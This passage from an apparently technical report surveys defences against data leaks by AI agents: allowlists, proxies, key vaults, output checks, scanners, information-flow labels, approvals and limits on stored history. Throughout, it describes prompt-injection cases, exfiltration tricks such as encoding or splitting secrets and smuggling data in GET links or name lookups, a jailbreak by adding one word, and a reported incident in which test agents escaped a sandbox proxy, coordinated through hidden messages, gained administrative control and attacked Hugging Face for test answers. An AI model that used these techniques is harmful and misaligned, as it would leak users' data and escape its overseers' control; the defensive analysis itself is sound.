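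5. Squid doesn't find evil.com on the allowlist, so it refuses the connection and logs the attempt. The token never leaves the machine.

If the command had requested a permitted site such as api.github.com, Squid would have connected to it and relayed the encrypted traffic without reading it.

A second set of rules runs on the host, the machine that runs both containers. These rules let Squid connect to the internet, allow name lookups, and drop almost all other traffic from the private network. They also apply to any new container the agent starts. If Squid crashes, the agent loses its connection and can't go around the proxy. The firewall also drops traffic that doesn't use web protocols, so an agent that has to log in to a remote server over SSH needs extra rules.

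Squid normally reads only the site's name, so it can't tell a download from an upload, or the company's repository from a stranger's. GitHub offers an optional mode that decrypts the traffic and checks the full address. But the proxy can then read everything the agent sends, and programs that accept only a particular security certificate stop working.

### Why the agent must not control the rules

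An attacker who controls an agent's commands can change any setting those commands can edit, including the one that controls whether many programs use a proxy. Changing that setting doesn't get past GitHub's firewall, because the operating system redirects the connection regardless of the program's settings. The firewall's setup process also drops its permission to edit the network rules before the agent starts. Brooker (2026) describes a similar design, in which an agent can't bypass the gateway to its tools because the surrounding system stops it from sending data anywhere else.

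Checking the text of each command is less reliable. Willison describes an attack on the data company Snowflake's agent, which ran certain commands without asking the user, including "cat", which normally prints a file. An attacker hid an instruction in a repository's README file, and the agent ran a command that began with "cat" but also downloaded and ran a program. Snowflake has since fixed the flaw. Willison doesn't trust lists of safe commands and prefers to assume that a command could do anything its process has permission to do.

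Even rules on the host depend on the container to confine the agent. Anyone who gains full administrative control of the host can delete GitHub's rules and connect anywhere. GitHub accepts this risk because an intruder with that much control could already read the machine's secrets, and because each job normally gets a new machine.

Some models can break out of ordinary virtual machines. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a Trail of Bits security blog post about a test in which GPT 5.6-Cyber broke out often enough to convince the tester that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain such a model. Even giving the virtual machine a display added flaws that an agent could exploit. A company that runs models with strong hacking skills could enforce its network rules on a separate machine, so that breaking out of the virtual machine wouldn't be enough to remove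 them.

### Product defaults

The table compares three hosted products. The information on Codex cloud, OpenAI's hosted coding agent, comes from OpenAI's *Agent internet access* as of 9 May 2026. The information on GitHub's Copilot cloud agent comes from GitHub as of 25 August, and the information on Claude Managed Agents comes from Anthropic as of 24 November.

| | Codex cloud | Copilot cloud agent | Claude Managed Agents |
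|---|---|---|---|
| Network during setup | Open | Outside the firewall's control | Installing listed packages in limited mode requires the package option |
| Network while the agent works | Off by default | Allowlist by default | Limited or unrestricted mode; limited mode allows no sites until the operator adds some |
| Ready-made list | About 70 domains, including github.com, google.com and azure.com | Package sources, certificate authorities and browser downloads, plus GitHub's own hosts | Package sources and code hosts, including github.com |
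| What one entry covers | A domain | A domain with all its subdomains, or one path on a site | One exact host, or all subdomains of a domain |

Codex cloud has the strictest default, with the network off while the agent works. A user who turns it on can start from an empty list of allowed domains, the ready-made list or full access. The user can also limit requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which programs normally use to fetch information. This blocks the types that usually send or change data, such as POST.

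Installing software in Claude Managed Agents can open more of the network than an operator expects. To have the service install even one Python library in limited mode, an operator has to turn on the package option, which also lets the container reach GitHub, GitLab and the package sources for several other programming languages. The service rejects the request if the operator only lists the Python sites by hand. Anthropic can also change the list of sites this option allows, so operators who have checked it should recheck it later.

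Copilot's firewall applies only to processes that the agent starts with its shell tool, so it doesn't cover MCP servers or setup steps. GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass it. By default, repository administrators can add to the list of allowed sites, though the organization's owners can prevent this.

When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot posts a warning on the proposed code change, listing the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. This helps people notice an attack. But if the agent had put a customer's name in the address, the warning could reveal that name to everyone who can read the proposed change, which on a public repository means anyone.

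The same allowlist entry can also mean different things in different products. An entry for example.com covers shop.example.com in Copilot but not in Claude Managed Agents, so a company that copies its list from Claude Managed Agents to Copilot may permit many more sites than it intended.

### Hard cases for allowlists

An allowlist works best when the company controls everything at each address, but many sites that agents need are open to anyone. *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026), by the security company PromptArmor, warns about npm, the main source of JavaScript packages. Anyone can open a free npm account and publish a package, so a malicious instruction could make an agent publish stolen data in a package. The leaked screenshots and the Claude Cowork case showed the same problem with GitHub and Anthropic's own API.

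A wildcard can also cover other people's accounts. If a developer permits every address ending in amazonaws.com so that an agent can reach one storage folder on Amazon's cloud, the list also permits folders that other Amazon customers create, including an attacker's. PromptArmor advises permitting only the exact address. GitHub Agentic Workflows has a strict mode that rejects wildcards before a workflow runs. An entry without a wildcard can have the same effect if a product applies it to subdomains. OpenAI's ready-made list includes azure.com, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether that entry covers subdomains. If it does, an attacker could rent a virtual machine from Microsoft and get an address that the list permits.

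A fetch-only rule limits some damage, since publishing a package or posting a comment normally requires one of the blocked request types. But a GET request can still carry data in its address. PromptArmor gives the example of Google Forms, where a link can contain the answers to a form's questions. An attacker could create a form and have the agent fetch a link that includes a password as one of the answers. The request would go to docs.google.com, which many companies permit because their employees keep documents there.

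Name lookups can also carry data out, so they need their own rule. GitHub's firewall lets the agent send lookups only to approved resolvers, which are Google's by default. This stops the agent from contacting a resolver that an attacker runs. But the firewall's published rules don't check the name being looked up, so Google's resolver would still pass on a lookup for a name in the attacker's domain. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* describes a stronger rule that filters lookups with the same domain list used for connections. Another option is to turn off lookups in the agent's container and have the proxy look up permitted names itself.

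An allowlist with only one entry can still fail if that entry is a package proxy. In 2026, agents in OpenAI's training and testing systems could connect only to a proxy that had internet access and fetched software packages for them. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) reports that by late May the agents had found a way through the proxy, using several flaws that its maker didn't know about. They later broke into the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The allowlist stopped the agents from connecting to other sites directly, but they could take over the proxy and use its connection.

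The proxy was Artifactory, one of the products that OpenHands recommends for storing local copies of packages. Such a server needs internet access if it fetches missing packages on demand, but not if it holds only packages that someone has already copied. Agents that can write to either kind of server can use it to pass information between jobs, as OpenAI's agents did by leaving messages on theirs.

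*Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported in October that researchers had found a way to get data past Vercel Sandbox's network filter through an approved server, and that Vercel had told the researchers it needed time to find a fix.

### Whether to allow any outbound path

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenHands argued that a sandbox should have no outbound path at all, even through a proxy. A proxy handles outside data, so it can have flaws that let an agent take it over and use its connections. If the package server had no route to the internet and a firewall dropped all other traffic, an agent that broke into the server would still be inside the company's network. Vercel, which sells sandboxes, warns that an agent doesn't have to break out of its virtual machine if the operator has overlooked a single network path.

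GitLab (2026) points out that the problem extends beyond AI developers' tests to any system that runs code and limits its connections to a list of permitted destinations, including many companies' automated software builds.

The break-in is weaker evidence about ordinary office agents because OpenAI was testing how well a model could attack computer systems and had turned off the model's safeguards. The model therefore had unusual ability and encouragement to look for flaws. But Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher quoted by Willison, thinks an open model from 2025 could have escaped most networks the same way if someone had built suitable hacking software around it. An attacker who controls an agent could supply that software.

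However, Green argues that agents need information to be useful, and much of it comes from the internet or from tools that connect to it. Green quotes an anonymous OpenAI security engineer who describes thousands of researchers changing the environments in which models train. Each change can undermine an assumption the security team relied on. Sealing an environment also makes it obvious to the model that it's in a test, so its behavior there may not predict its behavior elsewhere well.

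For companies that use agents, the main drawback of limiting connections is the work the agents can no longer do. Anthropic argues that this loss grows as agents become able to do what once took a person or a team. In October, *Forget the sandbox* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the security industry was looking for ways to control agents without making them less useful.

A company can set up different jobs differently. Jobs that can read customer records can run without a network when they don't need one, and jobs that need the open web can run in containers with no stored history. The dispute matters most for jobs that need both customer records and the open web, such as looking up each customer's current address online. The agent has to send customer data to outside sites to do these jobs, so the company has to control what it sends and who receives it.

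### Green's assessment of sandboxing

In September 2026, Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, assessed two opposing views on how to keep AI agents from escaping sandboxes. Many security engineers think AI developers just need to build better sandboxes. Many alignment researchers think a sufficiently intelligent agent will get around any sandbox, so developers must make sure it doesn't want to.

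Green agrees with the security engineers that the developers have contained their agents badly. An OpenAI team saw an agent posting on the improvised message board in late May and did nothing. OpenAI acted in early July, when the agents' traffic crashed the proxy, but it rebuilt the machine without fixing a known flaw. By 19 July, the agents had administrative control of a research cluster. Green thinks that after failures like these, nobody can tell whether the models or the poor infrastructure were to blame.

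But Green doubts that better sandboxes would be enough. He compares a sandbox for a useful agent to a prison with strong walls and an open front gate. The walls help by forcing all traffic through the gate, but guards then have to inspect everything that passes. Agents produce too much data for people to read, so another model would have to inspect it. That model would probably be cheaper and less capable than the agent it guards, and the company would have to trust it too. Green cites a report from the evaluation group METR that a model reviewing records of the Hugging Face attack often uncritically adopted the attacking agent's point of view.

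This argument is strongest when the inspector has to judge whether a piece of text is harmful. Some rules don't require that judgment. For example, a proxy can refuse to connect to an unlisted address without understanding the request.

Green's third concern is that agents are too willing to follow instructions from anyone who can give them text to read. In OpenAI's incident, one agent had decided that attacking Hugging Face was "clearly unethical", but changed course when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Messages that agents left in the shared package store also changed what the recipients did. Green expects that personal agents connected by email and shared documents could pass a malicious instruction from one to the next in the same way.

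Limits on connections would do little to stop an instruction from spreading between agents, because each agent could pass it on from inside its sandbox, using only channels its operator had approved. A stored copy of the instruction could also restart the spread later, as with memory poisoning.

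## Checking what a request carries and whose account it uses

In the Claude Cowork case, the allowlist checked where the upload was going but not whose account would receive it. Anthropic's API stores uploaded files in the account whose API key is sent with the request, and this request used the attacker's key. PromptArmor found the flaw, and Willison (2026) reported it in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* on 14 January.

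Anthropic fixed it with a proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine that intercepts traffic to the API and passes a request only if it carries the token issued for that session. Anthropic's servers couldn't make this check because they can't distinguish an upload made with the attacker's valid key from any other customer's request. Only the virtual machine has a record of which token belongs to the session. However, an agent that took full control of the virtual machine might be able to disable the proxy.

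This fix covers only one API. An operator who permits GitHub, or any other site where outsiders can have accounts, would need a similar check there.

Checking that a request uses the right account may not be enough to prevent a leak. Most of the leaked screenshots described earlier were in public repositories under employees' own usernames. A proxy that required the employee's token would have allowed those uploads. To block them, it would also have had to check whether the repository was public.

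### Keys added outside the container

A company can also keep keys out of the container altogether. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, as of November 2026, describes how Claude Managed Agents does this. Suppose an agent has to update a page in Notion, an online workspace for notes and documents:

1. The operator stores the Notion key in a vault outside the container and lists api.notion.com as the only host that may receive it.
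2. Anthropic puts a placeholder, a meaningless string, in the container where programs expect to find the key.
3. The agent's command sends a request to Notion with the placeholder in it.
4. As the request leaves, Anthropic replaces the placeholder with the real key.

If an injected instruction makes the agent send the placeholder to another site, that site receives only a meaningless string. If the agent prints its settings while fixing a bug, the transcript also gets only the placeholder. Using placeholders therefore prevents many of the copies of keys that would otherwise build up in transcripts.

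By default, Anthropic replaces placeholders with real keys in both the headers and the body of a request. The body often contains text the agent has been working on. If the agent copied its settings, including a placeholder, into a Notion page, the real key could appear there, visible to anyone with access to the page. The operator can limit the replacement to the headers, where most services look for a key.

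Anthropic replaces placeholders only in outgoing requests, so if a program exchanges its key for a temporary login token, the token enters the container unmasked. A later session could find it in the transcript. The method also fails for programs that use the key to calculate a signature inside the container, because they would sign with the placeholder.

Pluto Security tested Claude Managed Agents from inside the container in April 2026. It found that the agent could not access vault keys but could read ordinary environment variables, attached files and the standing instructions. An operator who pastes a key into any of those loses the vault's protection. Pluto Security also notes that an attacker who controls the agent can misuse its permissions without seeing the key.

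Docker's sandboxes work similarly on a user's own machine. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, as of December 2026, a proxy outside the sandbox overwrites the login header on encrypted requests to services it manages. This should also stop an attacker who puts a different key in that header, because the proxy would replace it with the user's.

None of this protects Monday's customer rows, because the agent has to read customers' names to find duplicates. A placeholder works for a key because the program sending it doesn't need to know the real one. A vault also doesn't remove keys from old transcripts, so a company that adopts one should replace any key that an agent might already have printed.

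### GitHub's safe outputs

GitHub Agentic Workflows separates the agent from the permission to publish. GitHub calls this system safe outputs. For a workflow that answers public issues, it works as follows:

1. The agent runs with read-only permissions. When the model calls the tool for adding a comment, the system saves the proposed text in a file and posts nothing.
2. When the agent finishes, a program searches the output files for the exact values of the secrets that the workflow uses. It replaces each one with its first three characters and some asterisks.
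3. A separate job, with no write permissions, gives the proposed comment and the workflow's instructions to another model. That model looks for signs of prompt injection, leaked credentials and malicious code.
4. If the model finds a problem, or the check itself fails, the workflow stops and nothing is published.
5. Otherwise, a third job, which has permission to write comments, cleans up the text and posts it.

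An agent that an attacker controls can't skip the check, because it never has permission to post. The workflow's author decides which kinds of output to allow, but according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, as of November 2026, a workflow whose author lists none can still create one issue per run by default. On a public repository, that gives the agent a public channel the author didn't choose.

The protection depends on what the check can recognize. As of April 2026, GitHub's *Threat Detection* said that the check used the same AI engine as the agent by default, and that authors could add their own scanners or turn the check off. In the GitLost attack, the leaked text was a README file from a private repository. It didn't need to contain a password or malicious code, and similar text appears on thousands of public pages. The checking model also receives only the saved files and can't access the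 repositories, so it may be unable to identify a passage as private.

GitHub's other guardrails relied on the agent's own model to refuse a malicious request. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that adding the word "additionally" to the request made the model comply.

### Content scanning

A scanner reads outgoing text and blocks anything that looks sensitive. It works best when the agent accidentally sends unaltered data in a fixed format, such as a cloud key that always starts with the same letters.

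GitHub's search for exact values is narrower. It can find only secrets already available to the workflow, so it would miss a database password that an earlier session wrote to a memory file. It would also miss one of the workflow's own secrets if the agent had altered it.

An agent that can run programs can disguise a password by writing it backward, replacing each letter with a number or using base64, a common way of writing any data in ordinary letters and digits. The recipient can easily reverse the change, but the scanner has to test for many possible changes. Docker's proxy checks services' replies for keys it has added to requests, looking for each key in its original form and in three common encodings, including base64. Docker warns that the proxy can miss other changes, such as a key split across separate fields.

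Splitting a secret across requests works because a scanner that checks one request at a time won't detect a key if each request contains only five characters of it. Even the small model that Lan and colleagues tested sometimes managed to do this. A scanner that kept earlier requests could reassemble the pieces, but it would have to identify which ones belong together, and it would also accumulate its own sensitive history.

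A scanner can't recognize data that has been encrypted, because encrypted text looks random. Blocking everything that looks random would also block images and compressed files. Customer data is hard to detect even when it isn't disguised, because a name and a phone number could come from the company's records or from a public contact page.

GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes the same problem with filters on text that agents read, calling such filtering a "cat-and-mouse game" in which attackers learn to rephrase and split their text. Stricter filters also block more legitimate text, until the system becomes unusable.

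### Volume limits

A limit on how much an agent can send doesn't require anyone to understand the content. If a company lets each container send 1 MB a day, sending Willison's 379 MB of transcripts would take 379 days. If the company also deletes transcripts after 30 days, only about 30 MB could be sent before the rest was deleted, though compression would let an attacker fit more into each megabyte.

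A daily limit of 1 MB would still let out many secrets. A typical key might be 40 bytes long, so the limit would allow 25,000 keys, or 10,000 customer records at 100 bytes each. An attacker doesn't need the whole history, because the agent can search it for passwords and send only the matches. The company could choose a much lower limit, but one that stopped a 40-byte key would also stop almost every useful reply.

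Volume limits therefore help against bulk theft but do very little to protect small secrets. GitHub's limits on safe outputs are also meant to stop an agent from flooding a repository with posts. By default, a run can create one issue with up to 65,000 characters and ten attachments of 1 MB each. About 38 such runs could publish 379 MB.

### Information-flow control

Scanners try to work out from the text whether it is sensitive. Information-flow control instead records where data came from. Each piece of data gets a label listing who may read it. When a program combines data, the result gets a label too, and only people who may read every source may read the result. If Ann, Ben and Cat may read one file, and Ben, Cat and Dan may read another, a summary of both gets the label

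{Ann, Ben, Cat} ∩ {Ben, Cat, Dan} = {Ben, Cat}

Before sending data, the system checks whether the data's label lists the recipient. Many systems also label data as trusted or untrusted, and treat a result as untrusted if any of its sources is untrusted.

This nearly enforces the definition of exposure directly, because it checks each item against each channel. Monday's customer rows would be labeled with the employee and the model provider. If a command on Tuesday read the transcript and then tried to contact the documentation site, the system would block the request because the site isn't on the label. Encoding the rows wouldn't get them past the check, because the encoded text would inherit the same label.

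Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe two early systems for agents, CaMeL and FIDES. CaMeL uses two models. One turns the user's request into a program without seeing any untrusted text, and the other reads untrusted text but can't change the program. Each value in the program carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and every tool has a policy that checks these records. The protection therefore depends on someone writing each policy correctly. FIDES keeps one label for everything the planning model has seen so far, and blocks any tool call that the label doesn't allow.

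FIDES probably enforces its rules with fixed checks, as Girrens and Wang describe. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) also describe fixed checks in *FLOWSH*, and their account is more reliable because several of the people who built FIDES also worked on FLOWSH. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) says instead that a language model enforces the rules, so an attacker could persuade it not to.

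### Labels for shell commands

CaMeL and FIDES are easiest to apply to tools with predictable effects, such as one that sends an email. A shell command can run any program, so nobody can reliably tell in advance which files it will read. FLOWSH, built mainly at Microsoft, monitors each command as it runs. It records every file the command opens and every site it contacts, and adds their labels to the command's own. A proxy checks the combined label before each request leaves. The proxy treats even a request to read a page as sending data. FLOWSH keeps the command's file changes in a temporary layer until it has checked them.

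Kim and colleagues tested FLOWSH with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks, such as planning a week from messages and a calendar, and ran each task three times. They also ran 19 attacks, assuming the worst case, in which the attacker fully controls the model's output once the model has read the malicious text. They compared FLOWSH with three ordinary sandboxes and a simpler system that labels only what the agent has seen.

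In one setting, nobody could approve anything. In the other, an ideal approver refused every action that an attack had caused and allowed everything else.

| System | Tasks completed without approvals | Successful attacks without approvals | Tasks completed with approvals | Approval requests per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive sandbox | 94% | 51 of 51 | 96% | 6.7 |
| Standard sandbox, with an allowlist | 76% | 3 of 39 | 76% | 5.7 |
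| Strict sandbox | 47% | 0 of 39 | 47% | 0 |
| Labels for the agent only | 35% | 0 of 32 | 61% | 1.8 |
| FLOWSH | 59% | 0 of 40 | 88% | 1.2 |

FLOWSH stopped every attack. With approvals, it completed nearly as many tasks as the permissive sandbox while asking for approval far less often. But the test doesn't show that labels prevent leaks better than an allowlist. All three successful attacks on the standard sandbox overwrote a file, and none sent data out. The attacks that tried to steal data used the attacker's own server, which the allowlist blocked. A fairer comparison would include attacks through permitted sites, as in the Cowork case.

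FLOWSH might fail such a test too, because it assigns one label to each site and doesn't check which account a request uses. If the company lists Anthropic's API as an allowed reader of its files, FLOWSH would also allow an upload to an attacker's account there. Kim and colleagues suggest considering keys in future work. For now, a company would need both the labels and an account check like Cowork's.

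Without approvals, FLOWSH completed only 6 of 27 runs of the hardest tasks, which combined private data with untrusted text. Those are two parts of the lethal trifecta, and most of these tasks also require the third, sending something out. Labels can identify the dangerous step, but someone still has to decide whether to allow it.

The rules used in the tests also had an exception. A command that had read only trusted data could send it anywhere, even if the data was private, because no attacker could have influenced the command. The exception therefore doesn't stop an agent from leaking private data by its own mistake. If Tuesday's agent had read nothing untrusted yet and searched the documentation site for an error message containing a customer's name, the exception would let the name out. Kim and colleagues note that a company can remove the exception but may then get more approval requests.

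### Whether labels survive storage

Labels help with stored history only if they are still attached when a later session reads the data. A system that keeps labels only in a running program's memory loses them when the session ends, so rows labeled on Monday would look like any other text on Tuesday.

FLOWSH saves each label with its file, in a part of the disk's records that commands in the sandbox can't change, so the label survives new sessions and restarts. Files that existed before FLOWSH was installed have no labels, so the company has to choose a default. In the example settings, the default is untrusted and readable only by the user, which is sensible for old transcripts.

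A file can still lose its label when it leaves the disk. Git doesn't save these labels, so if an agent commits a memory note to a repository and another container downloads it, the note arrives without one. FLOWSH would then give it whatever label the company has chosen for all downloads from that site. If that label is "public", later jobs could send the note anywhere.

*MemLineage* (2026) proposes labeling individual memory entries, so that text from an outside source keeps its label after many sessions. It also warns that labels need protection against tampering. Otherwise, an attacker who can write to the memory can relabel a malicious entry as trusted or, by the same method, a private one as public.

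Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, also stores a label with each saved result and restores the label when a later request uses that result. The model that plans a job receives only a description of each result, such as "invoice details", not its content. A summary inherits the label of its source, so a summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted.

On a benchmark in which later requests depend on earlier results, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time with SPA's labels on. The agent retrieved the saved result it needed in 89.9% of cases, compared with 95.4% without labels. But the share of tasks it completed fell from 62.5% to 35.3%, mainly because SPA blocked the use of untrusted text in important actions, and many ordinary tasks depend on using text that way. A company that wanted only to prevent leaks, and so checked only who may read the data, might see a smaller drop in completed tasks.

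Labels also tend to become stricter over time. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels become useless. FLOWSH counts a file as read as soon as a command opens it, and gives the file's labels to everything the command writes. If Tuesday's agent searched its whole home directory for "install", the search would open Monday's transcript, and the results would get the customer label even if they contained nothing private. After a few months in a shared container, most of the agent's notes might have that label, and a job that read them would need approval for almost every web request.

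A more selective system would check whether the outgoing text reveals anything private. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* describes a checker that receives both the text and all the private records that might have influenced it. By comparing them, the checker can catch paraphrases and coded references that a scanner would miss. The company must therefore also trust the checker with all those records.

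### Human approval

A person is often the last check before data leaves. In Anthropic's usage data, Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users were careless. But someone who has just approved dozens of harmless requests is likely to approve the next one too.

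People may also lack the information they need to judge a request. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a malicious paper contains instructions for the agent to install a comparison tool and run it on a confidential design document. The user sees a request to run a tool with an ordinary name. The command doesn't show that the tool will send the document to an attacker.

People might make better decisions about permission requests if the requests were fewer and clearer. Anthropic reports that adding a sandbox to Claude Code cut permission requests by 84%. In FLOWSH's tests, the first request was for the attack itself in 39 of 45 attacked runs, so the approver hadn't become used to approving harmless requests. FLOWSH can also tell the approver that private data is about to go to a particular site. But the approver in those tests never made mistakes, and Kim and colleagues say nobody has yet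 checked whether this information helps real people decide.

A record of approvals is useful after a leak because it shows who agreed to the request and when, though it can't show whether they understood what they were approving.

### Logs and marker data

After data has left, logs help people find out what happened. In GitHub's agent workflows, the firewall logs destinations, the proxy for model calls logs details of those calls, and the connector gateway logs each tool call. GitHub says investigators can use these records to reconstruct everything an agent did.

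Anthropic is more pessimistic, saying that after a malicious tool result has made an agent leak data, "the log just shows a successful, authorized API call". The two views are compatible, because a detailed log can help someone who already suspects a leak but may contain nothing that would make anyone suspect one. In the Cowork case, a log of destinations would have shown only ordinary traffic to Anthropic. To reveal the attack, the log would have had to record which account each request used.

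*Ghost in the Agent* presents NeuroTaint, which automatically searches an agent's logs after the event to work out whether text from one source influenced a later action, including through memory. On its 400 test scenarios, it was much better at finding these connections than a system modeled on FIDES. It can find paraphrased data, but only after the agent has sent it.

Marker data can give the company a reason to suspect a leak. The company plants a fake item in the stored history, such as a nonexistent customer with an email address that nobody else knows. If a message arrives at that address, someone outside has the record. A fake password can raise an alarm when someone tries to use it. The canary string that Anthropic's staff added to a Slack thread was another example of a marker. If each session's history has a different marker, an alert also shows which session's data leaked.

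If no alarm goes off, that doesn't prove the data is safe. Suppose a leak contains a random 1% of the stored items. With 10 markers in the history, the chance that the leak includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 10%

With 100 markers, the chance rises to about 63%, but the agent could then mistake any of the 100 fake customers for real ones. An attacker who takes only one password will probably miss the markers, and one who takes everything may wait months before using any of it. After an alert, the company can change a leaked password, but it can't make a customer's phone number private again.

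## Limiting what history a job can read

An agent can't send data it can't read. If the company keeps Monday's transcript out of Tuesday's container, Tuesday's agent can't leak it through any channel, including ones nobody has thought of. Closing one channel may still leave the agent another. With the transcript absent, the agent would find no customer rows, whether a malicious page, a harmful prompt, a backdoored model or an overeager one made it search for them.

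Limiting what history a job can read protects only old data. Monday's agent has to read the customer file to do its job, so that job still needs limits on its connections and requests. Restricting the history also makes it less useful to the company.

| Method | Effect on resuming work | Effect on learning from past jobs | Effect on investigating a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh container per job | The agent has to rebuild its workspace | Lessons disappear unless someone saves them elsewhere | None, if the log is outside the container |
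| Separate stores | None within a store | Lessons stay within one project or sensitivity level | None |
| Removing secrets before saving | The agent has to get the secret again | Little | The record may not show which secret leaked |
| Shorter retention | Work can resume only until deletion | Only recent jobs can teach anything | A leak found late may have no record |
| Saving nothing | Work can't resume | The agent learns nothing | Only outside logs remain |

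### A fresh container for each job

An operator can start every job in a new container and destroy it afterward. Anthropic does this for each session in Claude Managed Agents, and sessions share no files even when they use the same settings. If Tuesday's job ran there as a new session, its container would have no transcript, scratch files or package cache from Monday.

The company in the example kept Monday's container to avoid reinstalling software. In Managed Agents, the operator can list the necessary packages once, and the service installs them for every session.

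Replacing what the agent has learned is harder. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, a customer says its agents verify documents 30% faster because they remember common problems from one session to the next. Anthropic published the figure to promote the feature, so other companies may gain less.

Two jobs can share a container even if each session gets a new one. According to Anthropic's *Start a session*, a session keeps its conversation history across several requests. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) explains that the service also saves the state of a session's container when the session goes idle, so that work can resume. If an employee typed Tuesday's request into Monday's session, the agent would still have the customer rows.

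OpenAI's Codex cloud also removes some data partway through a job. The setup script can use secrets that the user has configured, but the service removes them before the agent starts. This works for a password that only the setup script needs, such as one for downloading private packages. But if the script writes the password to a file, the agent may still find it there.

### The session log in Claude Managed Agents

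Commands in Anthropic's Managed Agents can't open the session log, which is outside the container, but the harness can fetch parts of it with getEvents(). The harness can therefore put a customer row back into the prompt hours after it dropped out, within the same session.

The logs of other sessions are harder for the agent to reach. Anthropic's *Tools* lists eight built-in tools, which run commands, work with files, search the web and fetch pages. None reads session logs, but an operator could add a custom tool that does. A command could also download old logs through Anthropic's API if someone had left an API key in the container and the network rules allowed the connection.

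Most old data gets into a session because the operator attaches it. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes memory stores, collections of text documents that appear in the container as ordinary folders. The table shows what an agent could read as of late 2026.

| Material | What the agent can read |
|---|---|
| Log of the current session | Whatever the harness puts in the prompt |
| Logs of other sessions | Nothing, with the built-in tools |
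| Attached memory stores | Everything in them |
| Attached files and repositories | Everything in them |
| Tool outputs over 100,000 characters | Everything, because the service saves them as files in the container |
| Earlier versions of memory notes | Nothing, unless the agent can call the API |

Anthropic states that attached files, memory stores and repositories stay available in the limited network mode, even if the operator has permitted no sites. This helps offline jobs that need old notes, but an operator who wants to keep history away from a job has to leave the memory store out when creating the session, because nobody can add or remove a store later.

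An agent can also leak history through an attached repository. Anthropic sets up repositories so that the agent can push changes to them without handling the login token. Before treating a session with an attached repository as offline, an operator should test whether the agent can still push changes when no sites are permitted.

### Separate stores

A company can keep old data without letting every job read it. For example, it could keep one memory store for customer work and another for software notes, and attach only the software notes to Tuesday's job. Anthropic suggests a store for each user, team or project, and a session can have up to eight stores. A company could also divide its stores by sensitivity, much like the session labels in Sandhu's version of the Chinese Wall.

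The agent then loses lessons that would be useful in both places. If it learned how to fix a broken tool on Monday and saved the fix with the customer notes, a job on Tuesday that can't read those notes would have to work out the fix again or wait for someone to copy it over.

An operator can also make a store read-only, which Anthropic recommended in June 2026 as a protection against memory poisoning. The agent can still read everything in the store and send it out.

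Separation depends on putting each note in the right store from the start. Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for Slack, shares notes from public channels across the whole workspace and gives each private channel its own store, according to Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers*. If someone makes a public channel private, its new notes go into a separate store, but the old ones remain readable from other channels, as Anthropic's *Data lifecycle and deletion* explained in August 2026. Anthropic advises asking an Owner, a type of administrator, to delete any that shouldn't stay shared.

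Some products are starting to share memory because users dislike repeating themselves. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* that Claude's chat product and Cowork would share one memory. TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* cites a report in The Register that users can't keep the two products' memories separate on one account while memory is on. Cowork could therefore have access to something a user mentioned in a chat during an unrelated office task. To keep them separate, a user would need two accounts or would have to turn memory off.

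An agent can also copy data out of its store. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* advises developers to attach only the storage an agent needs. When the system saves a workspace, it leaves out attached remote storage. But if the agent has copied a customer row from that storage into a report in the workspace, the saved workspace will include that row.

### Encryption and file permissions

If a company keeps everything on one disk and encrypts the sensitive files, an agent can still read them. Encryption at rest keeps files unreadable to someone who steals the disk, but the operating system decrypts a file for any program with permission to open it, and that includes the agent's commands.

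Encrypting the transcripts protects them from a later job only if the agent's commands in that job can't read the key. A separate service could hold the key and release it only to jobs allowed to read customer records.

File permissions don't stop an agent's next session from reading saved transcripts if the agent's commands run under the same user account as the harness that saved them. They can still keep out a colleague with another account on the same computer.

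File permissions help protect the history if the agent's commands run under a different account from the one that owns it. OpenAI lets developers create separate accounts inside a sandbox if the hosting provider supports them. A sandbox can also block particular folders. OpenAI calls this a deny-read rule in Codex, and Anthropic recommends rules against reading credential files in Claude Code. A company could block the transcript folder in the same way, then test the rule by trying to open a transcript with a shell command. The command would still work if the rule covered only the harness's own file-reading tool. Blocking the folder also doesn't protect copies stored elsewhere.

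### Removing secrets before saving

Another approach is to leave the most dangerous parts out of the saved history. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, Codex can turn past conversations into memory files and removes secrets from the text it generates for them. This redaction doesn't remove a password from the original conversation.

claude-mem's *private tags* describes a method that relies on the user. claude-mem is a third-party memory tool that deletes any text between two tags before it stores a session. The model can still read the text during the session, so the tags protect it from later jobs but not from the current one. They also don't help with a password that a command prints unexpectedly, because nobody has tagged it.

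Automatic removal has the weaknesses of any content scanner, as Xia and Park showed in their test with planted credentials. Even if it worked perfectly, a record of Monday's job with every name and phone number removed would be of little use to someone who wanted to resume the job.

A company can also erase secrets that have already been saved. Anthropic lets operators erase the content of an old version of a memory note while keeping the record of who changed it and when. To erase the current version, they must first replace it or delete the note. Any job that ran before the secret was erased may already have read it, so the company should still change a leaked password.

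### Shorter retention

The earlier illustration assumed 10 jobs a day, two sensitive items per job and an independent 0.1% chance of a leak from each job. With 30 days of history, each item had about a 26% chance of leaking. If the company kept history for one day, only 10 jobs could read each item:

1 − 0.999^10 ≈ 1%

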